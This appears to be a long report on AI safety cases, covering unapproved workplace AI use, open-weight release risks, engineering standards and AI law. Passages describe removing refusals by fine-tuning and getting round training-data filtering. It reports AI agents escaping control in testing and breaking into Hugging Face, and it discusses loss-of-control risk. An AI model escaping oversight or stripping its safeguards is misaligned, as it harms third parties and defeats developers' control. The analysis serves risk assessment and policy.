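An employer could test whether an approved tool reduces unapproved use by giving it to some departments, chosen at random, a few months before the others. It could then compare traffic to personal accounts in the two groups. The employer could test a ban the same way. None of these surveys ran such a test, so a safety case that assumes a ban will keep staff off other tools needs evidence from the company concerned.

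### Whether uncontrolled use is the norm

Using an AI tool without the employer's approval is common among office workers who use AI. It has not been established that most employees do so regularly, and the German and network data suggest that most do not. Calling most of this use "uncontrolled" is also too strong, because public chatbots come with their developers' safeguards.

Unapproved use can still defeat a safety case that relies on the deployer. The invented company in the example about human review needed to stop 75% of its agents' harmful actions. If its reviewers stop 90% of the actions they see, at most one harmful action in six can come from agents they don't know about. The company can't use the surveys to check whether it meets this limit, because they mostly count people who use chatbots, not the actions of unapproved agents.

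There are no comparable figures for use that breaks a developer's terms. Surveys that ask employees about company policy don't measure resale or the use of stolen API keys. The known cases, such as the contractors who used a stolen key to reach Anthropic's models, show that such use happens but not that it is common. The worked safety case showed that it can matter even if it is uncommon. Developers could provide better evidence by publishing how many accounts they close for false identities or resale, though this would leave out the accounts they fail to detect.

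There is even less workplace evidence about models that run outside any developer's control. Microsoft asked about consumer tools and PagerDuty gave ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini as examples of public tools, so their high percentages mostly describe services that developers still run. Network records don't show this use either, because a model on a laptop answers requests without sending anything over the network. To count these models, an employer has to search its computers, and it will miss any that staff run on their own machines at home.

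## Models that anyone can download and run

A developer that publishes a model for anyone to download can't delete other people's copies and usually doesn't know they exist. Because it has no controls over those copies and can't be sure that the people running them will add any, it has to argue that the model is safe enough in anybody's hands, or that releasing it adds little to the harm people can already do.

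### What the developer gives up at release

Suppose a developer publishes a model in March and learns in May that it gives useful help with a new kind of cyberattack. If the model ran only on the developer's servers, the developer could block those requests for everyone at once, but people have already downloaded this one. Hosting platforms such as Hugging Face can take down their copies, which will stop many casual users. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare et al., 2026) points out that determined people can still find the model elsewhere. The developer can publish a corrected version, but nobody has to install it, and an attacker has a good reason to keep the old one. A developer may also never learn about a problem like this, because it doesn't see the requests people send to downloaded copies.

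Every copy of a model keeps its training to refuse dangerous requests, but anyone who has the parameters can train the model further and remove the refusals. Only one skilled person has to do this, because that person can publish the altered version for everyone else. According to an update to the safety report by Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2025), modified open-weight image generators have become the most common tools for making AI-generated child sexual abuse material.

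Careless deployers can also remove safeguards without meaning to. Companies often fine-tune a model on their own documents to suit it to a particular job. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) imitated this by training several models further on harmless encyclopaedia articles. The researchers had added a safeguard against biological misuse to some of the models after the main training, and it quickly stopped working. A hospital that customises a model to write up patients' notes could therefore make it less safe than the version the developer tested, and nobody would know unless the hospital tested it again.

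Gomes (2026) points out in *The Open-Weight Paradox* that customers can also weaken the safeguards of closed models, through the fine-tuning services that some developers sell. But a developer that hosts the customised model can still monitor it and withdraw access.

### Managing risk without developer control

In November 2026, the AI safety organisation Concordia AI and the Chinese developer Z.AI published *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026), which covers open-weight models near the frontier. It starts from an earlier framework by Concordia AI and Shanghai AI Lab, identifies the steps that work only if the developer keeps control of the model, and proposes substitutes for them.

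| Step that assumes control | Why it fails after release | Substitute |
|---|---|---|
| Assess the model with its refusals, filters and monitoring in place | Anyone can remove them | Assess what a well-resourced group could get out of the model after further training |
| Check users' identities and close accounts | Nobody needs an account | Widen access in stages before publishing, and have hosting platforms check users |
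| Filter requests and answers | Whoever runs the copy can switch the filter off | Remove hazardous text from the training data, and supply optional filters for honest deployers |
| Watch for abuse | The developer sees no requests | Study public modified versions, abuse of similar hosted models, and shared incident warnings |
| Correct or withdraw a faulty model | Old copies stay in use | Decide before release, and afterwards rely on others to limit the damage |

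Most of the useful substitutes for a careful deployer come before release. Tse and colleagues acknowledge that indirect monitoring doesn't make up for being unable to see how people use the model. They also report that the original restrictions on use don't reliably carry over when people upload modified versions.

One proposal uses four dimensions to set limits on what a developer may release. The deployment environment is where people run the model and what oversight it has there, from a hospital's locked-down server to a computer in somebody's bedroom. The threat source is whoever or whatever could set off the harm, including malicious users, human error and faults in the model. The enabling capability is the ability that makes the harm possible, such as working out why a laboratory experiment failed. Societal resilience is how well a society can withstand the harm and recover from it,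 which depends, for example, on whether companies that sell synthetic DNA check their orders. A release crosses the limit when the environment, threats and capability together create more risk than society can absorb.

Publishing a model makes its environment less predictable and allows more threats, even if the model's abilities stay the same. Tse and colleagues therefore want developers to treat an open-weight model as dangerous at a lower level of measured capability than a closed one. Suppose a closed model scores 60 on a test of hazardous knowledge, and its developer considers it acceptable because filters block most dangerous requests. An open-weight model with the same score has no dependable filter, and further training might raise its score to 70, so its developer should judge it as an unfiltered model that scores 70.

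The framework gives no figures for how much lower the limit should be. It relies on an overall judgement, so two developers could apply it to the same model and reach different conclusions. Societal resilience is especially hard to judge, because it differs between countries and published parameters can be downloaded in any of them. A cautious developer would have to consider the least prepared country that the model is likely to reach.

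The outcome is one of three zones. Developers publish models in the green zone, restrict or stage the release of those in the yellow zone, and suspend the release of those in the red zone. Tse and colleagues offer Z.AI's own GLM-5.3 as an example of staging. Vetted security partners tested it first, then Z.AI widened access through an API and published the parameters after finishing its safety evaluations. The framework doesn't describe the results of those evaluations, so the example illustrates the procedure but can't show that the release decision was right.

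Tse and colleagues leave out the added risk of losing control of the AI, for example if a model pursues its own aims. They see no substantial evidence that open release increases this risk more than closed release does, and say they will include it if such evidence appears. They keep the earlier framework's absolute limits on loss of control, but don't adapt that part of the analysis to open-weight models.

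This reason is weaker than it sounds, because evidence of such behaviour would be hardest to find in private copies that nobody monitors. But Anthropic did not monitor specifically for sabotage by Opus 4.6 among its outside users either, so the practical difference may be small. Outside researchers can also examine an open-weight model's inner workings for signs of hidden aims.

### Testing the worst version others could make

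If a developer can't control what people do to its model, it can try the worst modifications itself before release. OpenAI did this with gpt-oss-120b, the larger of two open-weight models it released in August 2025. OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) asks whether an attacker could train the model further to reach the company's "High" level of danger in biology, chemistry or cybersecurity, and whether the release would significantly advance what open models can do in biology.

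Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) describe the tests in *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*. They assumed an attacker who had strong technical skills and millions of dollars for computing but could not build such a model from scratch. They trained one version to stop refusing unsafe requests, which brought its refusals close to zero while preserving its other abilities. They then trained versions to be as capable as possible in biology, using a web browser, and in cybersecurity, using hacking-contest problems.

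In OpenAI's four biology tests, the modified gpt-oss model scored one point higher than the company's closed model o3 on one test and lower on the other three. It was worse than human experts at finding errors in laboratory procedures. OpenAI had already judged o3 below the High level, and its safety group concluded that modified gpt-oss did not reach that level in biology, chemistry or cybersecurity.

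The answer to the second question was less clear. On most biology tests, another open-weight model already matched or nearly matched gpt-oss. But gpt-oss was clearly better than the others on a new test of laboratory troubleshooting. In outside tests by the nonprofit SecureBio, the modified version scored about three to five points higher than DeepSeek R1 with a browser. OpenAI did not train the rival models for harm, so it underestimated what people could already do with them. The true advance was probably smaller than these gaps.

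A test of an open-weight model can only show what the testers achieved. A more skilled group, or one with next year's methods, might get the same model to do more. The developer can write a new safety case when better methods appear, but if that case fails, the developer can't withdraw the copies people have already downloaded.

In 2026, the AI company Thinking Machines tested versions of its first models, Inkling and Inkling-Small, that had been trained to comply with harmful requests. The company's *A Safe Path to Open Weights* reports that these versions gave no new help with cyberattacks or with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, and performed much like existing open-weight models. Four outside organisations, including FAR.AI and Apollo Research, also tested Inkling before release and found no meaningful increase in risk.

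This is useful evidence, but weaker than OpenAI's. Thinking Machines describes removing the model's refusals but not training it to get better at dangerous tasks, and it gives no scores for the modified versions. Willison (2026) also notes in *Inkling* that the model card is much shorter than usual for an American developer. Still, many developers do less. Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues (2026) report in the *Singapore Consensus 2026* that worst-case tests of open-weight models remain uncommon, and that researchers don't yet know how to estimate the worst case rigorously.

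Worst-case testing supports an argument from incapability, which works only while the modified model is too weak to do serious harm. Several developers of closed models can no longer rely on that argument for biological misuse and have to rely on safeguards instead. Open-weight models are about three to twelve months behind closed ones, according to the *Singapore Consensus*. When an open-weight model reaches the same level, the argument will fail for it too, and its developer will have no dependable safeguards to replace it.

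### Leaving dangerous knowledge out of training

A developer might postpone that moment by making sure the model never learns the dangerous material. O'Brien and colleagues tested this in August 2025 by training 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch. They searched the training text for documents containing at least two terms from a list about biological threats. The stricter version of their filter removed every such document, about 8% of the main training text. In the other version, a classifier reviewed the flagged documents in the last phase of training and kept those it judged harmless. Filtering took less than 1% of the computing needed for training.

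To measure the effect of filtering, the researchers used biology questions that experts consider related to weapons but harmless in themselves, and left out those that other models could answer from the list of choices alone. The filtered models did no better than chance when they had to judge each possible answer separately, but they did about as well as an unfiltered model on unrelated subjects.

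The researchers then tried to teach the filtered models the missing biology. The protection held for up to 10,000 steps of further training on about 300 million tokens (short pieces of text), over ten times more than safeguards added after training had withstood. Training on the encyclopaedia articles didn't restore the missing knowledge either. This may be the most useful result for a careless deployer, because the protection doesn't depend on the hospital retesting the model after customising it.

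The barrier is still low in absolute terms. Each attack took about 17 hours on two advanced chips, and O'Brien and colleagues concede that anyone who could do this could probably continue for longer. They think good training material would be harder to get. The harmless questions and documents they used cost their creators more than $200,000, and dangerous material might be even harder to assemble.

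A filtered model can also use knowledge that somebody gives it. When the researchers gave the filtered models a passage containing the answer, the models answered well. Adding a second safeguard after training largely prevented this, but no combination of defences withstood both further training and supplied passages together. O'Brien and colleagues argue that if a model can find the information with a search tool, a person can too, so the model may add little. It could still help someone understand or apply the material, and whoever runs the copy decides which documents and tools it gets.

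The models were small and the questions mostly tested factual knowledge, so the results may not carry over to a frontier model. Thinking Machines raises the possibility that a capable model could work out what the filter removed. Partial filtering may also do little. OpenAI roughly halved some of the biology data for gpt-oss, and Wallace and colleagues found no substantial effect when they compared gpt-oss with a similar model trained on the full amount. Cybersecurity is harder to filter than biology because the skills for attacking software overlap heavily with those for writing it.

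Two papers from late 2026 question or extend the result. *Removing Information Content Does Not Certify Tamper Resistance in Open-Weight Models* (2026) describes complete filtering with a formula:

I(D_H; Θ) = 0

D_H is a sample of harmful text, Θ is the trained model's parameters, and I is their mutual information, or how much you can learn about one from the other. If the developer trains only on safe text chosen independently of D_H, the parameters contain no information about that particular sample. But the model may still learn some of the same skills from the safe text, and the formula doesn't measure how fast the model would learn the sample later.

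The paper also tests this on the models from *Deep Ignorance*. One can change some of a model's parameters without changing its answers. After such a change, the unfiltered model learned more slowly under attack than the strictly filtered one, although it had lost no knowledge. Resistance to retraining therefore depends partly on how the parameters are arranged. A safety case can't treat a count of training steps as a direct measure of what the model doesn't know, though this doesn't show that filtering is useless.

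Glarou and Jaggi (2026), in *DETER*, trained a model on filtered text while repeatedly pushing it to get worse at predicting medical text. An attacker then needed over 20 times as much medical text as after filtering alone to bring a model with one billion parameters up to the level of an unfiltered one. The model was even smaller than O'Brien's, and the knowledge they targeted was ordinary medicine. They also measured resistance by the amount of retraining needed, so someone would have to check whether their result holds up against a rewrite of the parameters.

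### The case for release

The dispute over open-weight models became prominent in July 2026, after the Chinese company Moonshot AI released Kimi K3, which came close to the leading American models. Nvidia's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), a letter with 25 signatories, urged policymakers not to restrict open models prematurely. It concedes that developers lose control of parameters once they publish them and that modified versions are hard to trace. Nvidia sells the chips that run such models, and several other signatories publish or host them, so they have a commercial interest in the outcome. Anthropic also has one, because it sells closed models.

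Releasing a model's parameters lets outsiders check the developer's claims. Thinking Machines credits access to open parameters for much of what researchers know about how shallow refusal training is. Such findings can help developers improve the next model, but they also help attackers and don't fix copies already in use.

Local control of data is a stronger benefit for many deployers. A hospital that declined to use Fable 5 because of the 30-day retention rule could run an open-weight model on its own servers, where no outside company sees its patients' records. It could keep its own logs and limit access, supervising the model as closely as it would a closed one. But once the model is published, careless deployers can run it just as freely.

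Supporters also argue that defenders need strong models to find weaknesses before attackers do. According to Thinking Machines, the team that won a US government contest in AI cybersecurity fine-tuned a model to find and repair software flaws. But AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* estimates that two leading open models performed like closed models released four to seven months earlier, compared with a gap of six to ten months for most of 2025. The institute warns that the shorter gap leaves defenders less time to prepare, according to The Decoder.

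The kind of harm probably determines whether defenders benefit more than attackers. A software company can often release a fix within days. In a statement for Anthropic, Dario Amodei argues that biology may be much worse for defenders, because a capable model might help someone make a pandemic virus quickly while a defence takes years. He wants safety tests for all sufficiently capable models, open and closed. Axios' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says he does not support open-weight AI ban* (2026) quotes him as having "never advocated" a ban.

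Gomes argues that restrictions on open models could push people towards suppliers with even less oversight, especially in countries that can't afford to train their own models. The evidence is indirect. It includes chip smuggling under export controls, but no measured shift from open models to worse ones. Restrictions by a single country would clearly have limited effect, though, if developers elsewhere kept releasing them.

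### Whether small additions stay small

OpenAI and Thinking Machines relied partly on the argument that their models added little to what people could already download. This makes sense for a single decision, because withholding a model prevents little harm if an equally capable one is freely available and just as easy to use.

A comparison between a downloadable model and other models has to cover more than test scores. Two models may score the same, but one may run on a cheaper computer or accept photographs of a failed experiment. Thinking Machines says it considered whether such features made harmful abilities easier to use. The other models should also be downloadable, because a closed model with the same abilities has filters and bans that slow an attacker down.

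The argument has a more serious problem when developers use it in turn, because each release raises the baseline for the next. The Decoder's report on a joint British and American evaluation says that Kimi K3 set a new high among open-weight models on offensive cybersecurity tasks, and that its safeguards did not block such work. A later model that only matches Kimi K3 adds little risk by this measure, even if it would have added a great deal a month before Kimi K3 came out.

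Suppose the risk from open models starts at 100 units of expected harm a year, and every developer considers an increase of up to 5% acceptable. If each release uses the full allowance, the risk after n releases is:

R(n) = 100 × 1.05^n

After 15 releases the total has more than doubled, to about 208 units, although every developer kept to the rule. In practice most releases would add less than 5%, and many would add nothing, but the rule itself does not limit the total.

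Bengio and colleagues' 2026 safety report and Tse and colleagues both warn about this accumulation. Tse and colleagues recommend that developers periodically check whether the overall trend calls for a different limit. They also let developers who are well behind the best closed models use simpler evaluations. That standard also moves as the best models improve, so a developer could stay a year behind them and still end up releasing a dangerous model. Tse and colleagues' absolute limits guard against this only if developers test their models against those limits even when the models are far behind.

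Measuring every release against a fixed starting point would account for small increases that add up. If developers had to keep the total within 20% of the original 100 units, the fourth release at 5% each would break the limit. But the fourth developer would be held back by the first three releases, and a competitor that ignored the limit could publish anyway. A safety case can't solve these problems by itself, but it can report both the increase over the latest models and the increase since a fixed date, so that readers can see when small steps have added up to a large total.

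### What is known about private copies

How carefully people run their copies matters mainly for preventing accidents, but the available figures mostly describe the supply of models. Gomes reports that Hugging Face hosted more than two million public models by 2025, and that free tools can run compressed versions on ordinary computers. These figures don't show how many copies are in use, or how many of the people running them restrict access, keep logs or retest the model after customising it.

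Nguyen and colleagues' study of flagged model files is the closest evidence on how careful deployers are, but it covers malicious code in the files, not how the models behave when running. An internet scan could count the model servers that answer requests from strangers, but it couldn't show what share of deployers leave their servers open, because it would miss every server behind a firewall.

To measure that share, researchers could randomly sample organisations that run their own models, try with permission to reach each server from outside, and ask to see last month's logs. The result would help them estimate accidents and judge how easily an intruder could take over someone else's model. They would learn little from it about deliberate misuse, because a person who intends harm can secure a server as well as anyone.

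## How engineering and law treat assumptions about the user

Makers of cars, machines and aircraft also lose control of their products after selling them, and have dealt with this problem far longer than AI developers. Their standards call for makers to write down what they assume about the user and to plan for users who do something else. European law has begun to put duties on AI deployers too, but the main ones don't apply until December 2027.

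### Certifying a part before anyone knows the car

A company that makes microcontrollers, the small computers inside a car's brakes or steering, sells the same chip to many carmakers and has to design it without knowing the finished cars. ISO 26262, the international standard for the safety of electronics in road vehicles, calls such a part a safety element out of context and has a procedure for it. *Design Assurance Evaluation of Microcontrollers for safety critical Avionics* (2018) describes this procedure as a tailored life cycle for developing generic components independently of any specific system. The chip maker assumes a context, designs and tests the chip for it, and gives the carmaker the assumptions along with the chip. The carmaker then has to confirm that the assumptions are true of its own design.

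Suppose the chip maker assumes that a separate circuit will restart the chip within 10 milliseconds if it freezes, but the circuit in a new delivery van takes 50. The chip works as designed, but its safety argument doesn't apply to this van. The carmaker can fit a faster circuit, or the chip maker can show that 50 milliseconds is still safe. Either way, someone finds the mismatch before the van goes on sale. The chip maker has stated a condition and the carmaker has supplied the evidence for it, as the top grade for a deployment condition requires.

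Following a standard doesn't guarantee that the list of assumptions is complete. *Assurance Cases as Foundation Stone for Auditing AI-enabled and Autonomous Systems* (2022) points out that a standard can require techniques for finding assumptions, but leaves implicit the claim that they will find them all. In an assurance case (a broader term that includes safety cases), the maker has to argue explicitly that the list is complete. A reviewer can then ask whether the manufacturer has considered how people will use the vehicle, and whether the supplier has considered how its part will fit into the vehicle.

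Aviation rules require more of the buyer as parts get more complex. According to *Assurance Benefits of ISO 26262 compliant Microcontrollers for safety-critical Avionics* (2018), a company that puts a bought-in microcontroller into aircraft equipment must check that the chip's usage domain, the conditions it will work under, fits the whole system's requirements. For a simple chip, the company only has to check the finished equipment. For a complex one, it must also test the chip itself, and for a highly complex one it must know how the chip can fail, and how often, in the chosen configuration. A frontier AI model is far more complex than any of these chips, but its customers don't even get the list of assumptions.

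### Misuse that the maker should expect

Written assumptions work between two engineering firms, but the van's driver will never confirm anything in writing. A second automotive standard, ISO 21448, therefore also covers what drivers do. It deals with hazards that arise when nothing has broken, for example when a camera fails to recognise a pedestrian. *On the validation of complex systems operating in open contexts* (2019) gives the standard's definition of safety, which covers hazards from such shortcomings and from "reasonably foreseeable misuse by persons".

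If a lane-keeping system's manual requires the driver to watch the road, a driver who reads messages instead is misusing the system. The maker's safety analysis still has to include this misuse, which is foreseeable because drivers read messages in ordinary cars. It doesn't have to include unforeseeable misuse, such as a driver climbing onto the roof. What counts as foreseeable depends on what is known about real users, so research on users can change it. Since Anthropic found that only 13.6% of testers refused a clearly dangerous command, a developer can hardly call inattentive approval unforeseeable.

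The 2019 paper traces the shortcomings that ISO 21448 covers to invalid assumptions, some of them unstated. According to the paper, the older methods are adequate for simple systems in a defined setting, but a complex system in an open setting, such as a car in city traffic, needs much more validation, which here means checking that the safety goals were the right ones. Many AI models work in settings at least as open as a city street.

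### Design, then guards, then instructions

ISO 12100, the general standard for safe machinery, ranks three types of protective measures. The maker of a paper cutter should first try to remove the hazard through design, perhaps by making the opening too narrow for a hand. If the machine can't work that way, the maker adds a safeguard, such as a sensor that stops the blade when a hand comes near. Warnings and instructions are only for the danger that remains.

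Machine safety ranks design changes above guards and guards above warnings, and each step down relies more on the user. An opening too narrow for a hand protects even a tired worker who has never seen the manual. A guard protects that worker until someone removes it, and a warning protects only people who read it and obey it every time. Article 9 of the EU's AI Act sets a similar order for developers of certain high-risk systems. They must reduce risks through design as far as is technically feasible, control the risks that remain, and give deployers information and, where appropriate, training.

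For an AI model, leaving dangerous text out of the training data is a design measure, a classifier on the developer's servers is a guard, and terms of service are instructions. A permission prompt is closer to a warning than a guard. It stops the agent until someone responds, but it protects only a person who reads it. By this ranking, Anthropic moved protection up a step when it replaced prompts with an automated classifier as the default in Claude Code.

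A higher-ranked measure doesn't necessarily work better. When OpenAI roughly halved some of the biology data for its open-weight models, researchers found no substantial effect, and a good classifier would probably have given more protection. The ranking is a guide to how much each measure depends on the user, so a safety case still needs measurements of how well each one works.

### The pilots that Boeing assumed

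Two Boeing 737 MAX 8 aircraft crashed, a Lion Air flight on October 29, 2018 and an Ethiopian Airlines flight on March 10, 2019, killing everyone on board. In both cases, the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS), software that could push the aircraft's nose down by itself, had activated when it should not have.

Boeing's safety assessments assumed that pilots would respond to faults with "immediate and appropriate" corrective action, Shepardson (2019) reported for Reuters. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which took part in the investigations, examined that assumption in *Assumptions Used in the Safety Assessment Process* (2019). It was concerned that the crews had not recognised the problem and reacted as Boeing had assumed. According to the Flight Safety Foundation, NTSB chairman Robert Sumwalt spoke of a gap between the assumptions and the experience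 of these crews, who "were faced with multiple alarms and alerts at the same time".

The NTSB criticised the certification process, in which the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), the US aviation regulator, let manufacturers make such assumptions without clear direction on how to do so. It stressed that it was not analysing the pilots' actions. Boeing's assumption could therefore be acceptable under the FAA's guidance and still be false. The pilots may also have lacked helpful information. The House Transportation Committee's *Final Committee Report* on the aircraft has a section on how Boeing rejected an indicator light for MCAS.

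The NTSB made seven recommendations. It wanted Boeing to reassess the aircraft using realistic pilot responses and, where necessary, to change the design, procedures or training. According to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2019), these changes were to reduce the likelihood and effect of "pilot actions that are inconsistent with manufacturer assumptions". The NTSB also wanted similar checks on most other passenger aircraft, and "robust tools and methods" for testing assumptions about pilots during certification.

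Boeing's planned correction relied less on the pilot. The revised MCAS would compare two sensors that measure the angle at which the wing meets the air, and could not operate if their readings differed by 5.5 degrees or more. Shepardson quotes the FAA's deputy administrator as saying that the system could operate only once unless the problem had been completely resolved. These limits would leave a slow or confused crew with a smaller problem.

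Airline pilots are trained and licensed, and their own lives depend on a quick response. If an assumption about them can fail, a developer needs good evidence before it assumes that an untrained office worker will stop an agent in time. But the two crashes can't be used to estimate how often reviewers of AI will fail. Investigators examined them because they were accidents, and the pilots had too many alarms, whereas a programmer who clicks through harmless prompts has too little to keep them alert. The method carries over best. The NTSB wanted manufacturers to consider pilots facing all the alerts that a real fault sets off. The equivalent for an AI agent would be to test reviewers while the agent is failing, other software is raising alerts and a customer is waiting.

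### What European law asks of deployers

The EU's AI Act distinguishes between a provider, which is roughly the developer, and a deployer. The German engineering association VDE quotes the Act's definition of a deployer as a person or body "using an AI system under its authority", unless the use is personal and non-professional. A company that uses AI to rank job applicants is clearly a deployer. It is less clear whether an employer is a deployer when its staff secretly use a chatbot it has banned.

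The European Commission's *Article 26* lists the duties of deployers of high-risk systems. They match several of the conditions in AI safety cases quite closely:

- Follow the instructions for use that come with the system.
- Assign human oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority, and support them.
- Monitor how the system operates, and suspend its use if there is reason to think that it may present a serious enough risk even when used as instructed.
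- Tell the provider and the authorities immediately about any serious incident the deployer identifies.
- Keep the system's automatic logs for at least six months, as far as the deployer controls them.

The incident duty would give some legal force to Anthropic's expectation that people will report serious misbehaviour. But it applies only once a deployer has identified an incident, so a company that doesn't look for incidents will have little to report. The six months that the logging duty requires is much longer than the 30 days that Anthropic keeps conversations, but it would probably not have been long enough for the January 2026 break-in that Anthropic discovered in August. The deployer also may not control the logs if they are on the developer's servers.

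These duties apply only to high-risk systems, which fall into two groups. The first is systems for listed uses, which include employment, education, credit assessment, law enforcement and critical infrastructure, according to the National Law Review. The second is AI in products already covered by EU safety law, such as medical devices. An ordinary company whose programmers use a coding agent would generally have no duties under Article 26, however much access it gives the agent.

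The duties were to start on August 2, 2026 for the listed uses and a year later for AI in regulated products. Less than a month before the first date, the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed them to December 2, 2027 and August 2, 2028, respectively, because technical standards and national authorities were not ready. Companies can also keep supplying a type of high-risk system that was on the market before the relevant date, without additional obligations, as long as its design doesn't change significantly, so some older systems may stay outside the rules for years.

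The regulation also moved machinery out of the main part of the AI Act. The European Commission must add equivalent rules to the separate machinery law by August 2028, but the articles it has to draw on don't include Article 26, which sets out the deployer's duties. RobotCorp, the invented robot maker, would probably face new rules on how it designs robots that contain AI, but the factory that runs the robot would not gain deployer duties from those rules.

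The same regulation weakened the AI literacy duty that applies to all deployers. They used to have to ensure that their staff had a sufficient level of AI literacy. Now they must take measures to support it, but don't have to guarantee that anyone reaches a particular level. Such a rule does little to support a safety case that assumes competent reviewers.

### The European version of a written assumption

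The amended AI Act has a procedure similar to the carmaker's. If a company turns a general chatbot into a tool for deciding who gets a loan, the company legally becomes the provider of a high-risk system. The chatbot's original provider then has to cooperate with the company, including by handing over technical documentation, explaining known limitations and ways the system fails, and giving access for testing.

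The original provider can avoid these obligations by clearly specifying that its system is not to be changed into a high-risk one. This written assumption of use is much weaker than the chip maker's, which prompts a check by the carmaker. The provider's statement ends its obligation to help, so a company that ignores the restriction must work out the model's limits alone.

A company that supplies a model for somebody else's high-risk system must also agree in writing on the information and help it will give. Free and open-source components are exempt, unless they are general-purpose AI models. This requirement seems hard to apply to open-weight models, since the developer often doesn't know who has downloaded them.

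The Act now addresses foreseeable misuse too, through a ban on AI systems that make child sexual abuse material or intimate images of people without their consent. The ban has only just begun to apply, since the Slovenian regulator AKOS gives its start date as December 2, 2026. A provider can break it without intending such material to be made, if the material is a foreseeable and reproducible result of the system and the system lacks reasonable safeguards against it. The European Union expects those safeguards to take account of people who try to get around them. Deployers break the ban only if they use a system for the purpose of making such material.

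This rule puts the burden on the developer, as ISO 12100 would. It doesn't cover results that require "significant technical modification", and the regulation lets regulators consider how a developer distributes a system, including open-source release. Training a model to remove its refusals might count as a significant modification. But a person who downloads a copy someone else has already altered modifies nothing, and the regulation is unclear about how to treat the original developer in that case.

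### American laws that bind the developer

Three American states regulate the largest developers instead of deployers. California's SB 53 has been in force since January 2026. According to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026), it requires developers to publish safety frameworks, protect whistleblowers and report incidents within 15 days. New York's RAISE Act covers developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue and requires them to report critical safety incidents within 72 hours. Illinois's SB 315 adds a requirement for annual independent audits, which Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026) describes as the first in a state law.

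| Law | Who has the duty | Main duties | Start |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 26 | Deployers of high-risk systems | Follow instructions, oversee, monitor, report incidents, keep logs | December 2027 for listed uses, August 2028 for regulated products |
| EU AI Act, ban on certain sexual images | Providers and deployers | Providers must guard against foreseeable misuse; deployers must not make the images | December 2026 |
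| California, SB 53 | Large frontier developers | Publish a safety framework, protect whistleblowers, report incidents | January 2026 |
| New York, RAISE Act | Large frontier developers | Publish a safety framework, report critical incidents | January 2027 |
| Illinois, SB 315 | Large frontier developers | Similar duties, with annual independent audits | January 2027, audits from 2028 |

The American approach is easier to enforce, because there are only a few such developers and many thousands of deployers. It also produces documents that outsiders can compare with a developer's conduct. Fortune's *OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim* (2026) reported in February that OpenAI denied a watchdog's accusation that it had broken California's new law. But none of these duties requires a customer to read a permission prompt or keep a log, so they do little for a safety case that depends on the customer.

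### California's suit against OpenAI

On November 16, 2026, California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI over the July attack in which its agents broke into Hugging Face. According to Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026), the suit relies on the state's law against unfair business practices and on public nuisance, which concerns interference with rights a community shares. Both cover much more than a law on AI would.

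The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* calls the attack "entirely foreseeable". It alleges that OpenAI knew its experimental models were dangerous, deliberately left off the safeguards it gives its public models, and tested them in a flawed environment without proper oversight. It also alleges that OpenAI missed or ignored signs in the preceding weeks that agents had got out, and learned of the attack only from Hugging Face. According to the complaint, OpenAI has admitted to losing control of agents more than 80 times during testing. Xinhua reports that the company had publicly disclosed only 27 such incidents.

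OpenAI's spokesperson, Drew Pusateri, replied that the suit appears to single out the company over a challenge that every major AI lab has identified (Boone, 2026, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*). He added that OpenAI has since strengthened its safeguards and published detailed technical and independent reports. The first point may help OpenAI argue that it was no more careless than its competitors. It does less to answer the claim of foreseeability, because a lab can foresee a problem that every lab has identified.

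The suit seeks $2,500 for each proven violation by each of the two defendants. If a court counted each of 80 incidents as one violation by each defendant, the total would be $400,000, a trivial sum for OpenAI, although a court could count violations differently. Bonta also wants OpenAI to change how it works and give up any profits from the alleged violations, which could cost it far more.

No court has yet tested these allegations, and they concern a developer's own experiments, so the suit does not directly address careless customers. Still, two of its claims bear on safety cases. The first is that OpenAI did not follow its own internal policies. In the worked safety case for misuse, the developer's written policies are the main evidence that safeguards will stay in place. If the allegation is true, such policies are weak evidence without records to support them. The second claim is that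 businesses and the public should not have to pay to protect themselves from unsafe experiments. A developer that relies on customers to supply the safeguards might face a similar objection, though a customer who chooses to switch off a control differs from Hugging Face, which had no say in OpenAI's tests.

### Whether a legal duty counts as evidence

A developer might cite Article 26 in a safety case and argue that deployers will monitor its system because the law requires it. This argument has some value, because a company that risks a penalty is more likely to keep logs, and a duty to keep records makes it possible to check its monitoring. But the 737 MAX shows that an assumption can satisfy the rules and still be wrong, so a safety case needs evidence of what deployers actually do.

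An invented example shows how coverage limits the value of a duty. Let k be the share of deployers that the duty covers, c the share of those that comply, and v the share of the others that keep usable logs voluntarily. The share of all deployers with usable logs is:

S = k × c + (1 − k) × v

Suppose a safety case depends on at least 80% of deployers keeping logs. If the duty to keep logs covers 30% of deployers, 90% of those comply, and 40% of the uncovered deployers keep logs anyway, the total share is 55%. Perfect compliance would raise it only to 58%. The developer would have to limit its claim to the covered deployers and then show that 90% of them actually comply.

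For now nobody can show that, because deployers don't have to comply with Article 26 until December 2027. An early and discouraging account by one practitioner, published by IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, describes companies that point to an organisational chart as proof of human oversight. Better proof would be a named reviewer with the authority to intervene, a defined trigger for doing so, and a record of what happens when the system behaves abnormally. According to the same account, most mid-sized companies have record-keeping policies but often can't prove that these cover the AI systems in question. One practitioner's observations aren't enough to give a value for c.

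A deployer can also comply with the law without doing what a safety case needs. Under Article 26, banks and other financial institutions fulfil the monitoring duty by following existing rules on internal governance, so a bank could in principle comply fully without watching for the particular failure that worries the developer. *The BIG Argument for AI Safety Cases* (Habli, Hawkins and colleagues, 2025) notes that the review of the 2006 loss of a Royal Air Force Nimrod aircraft highlighted how safety cases can also turn into a bureaucratic paper exercise.

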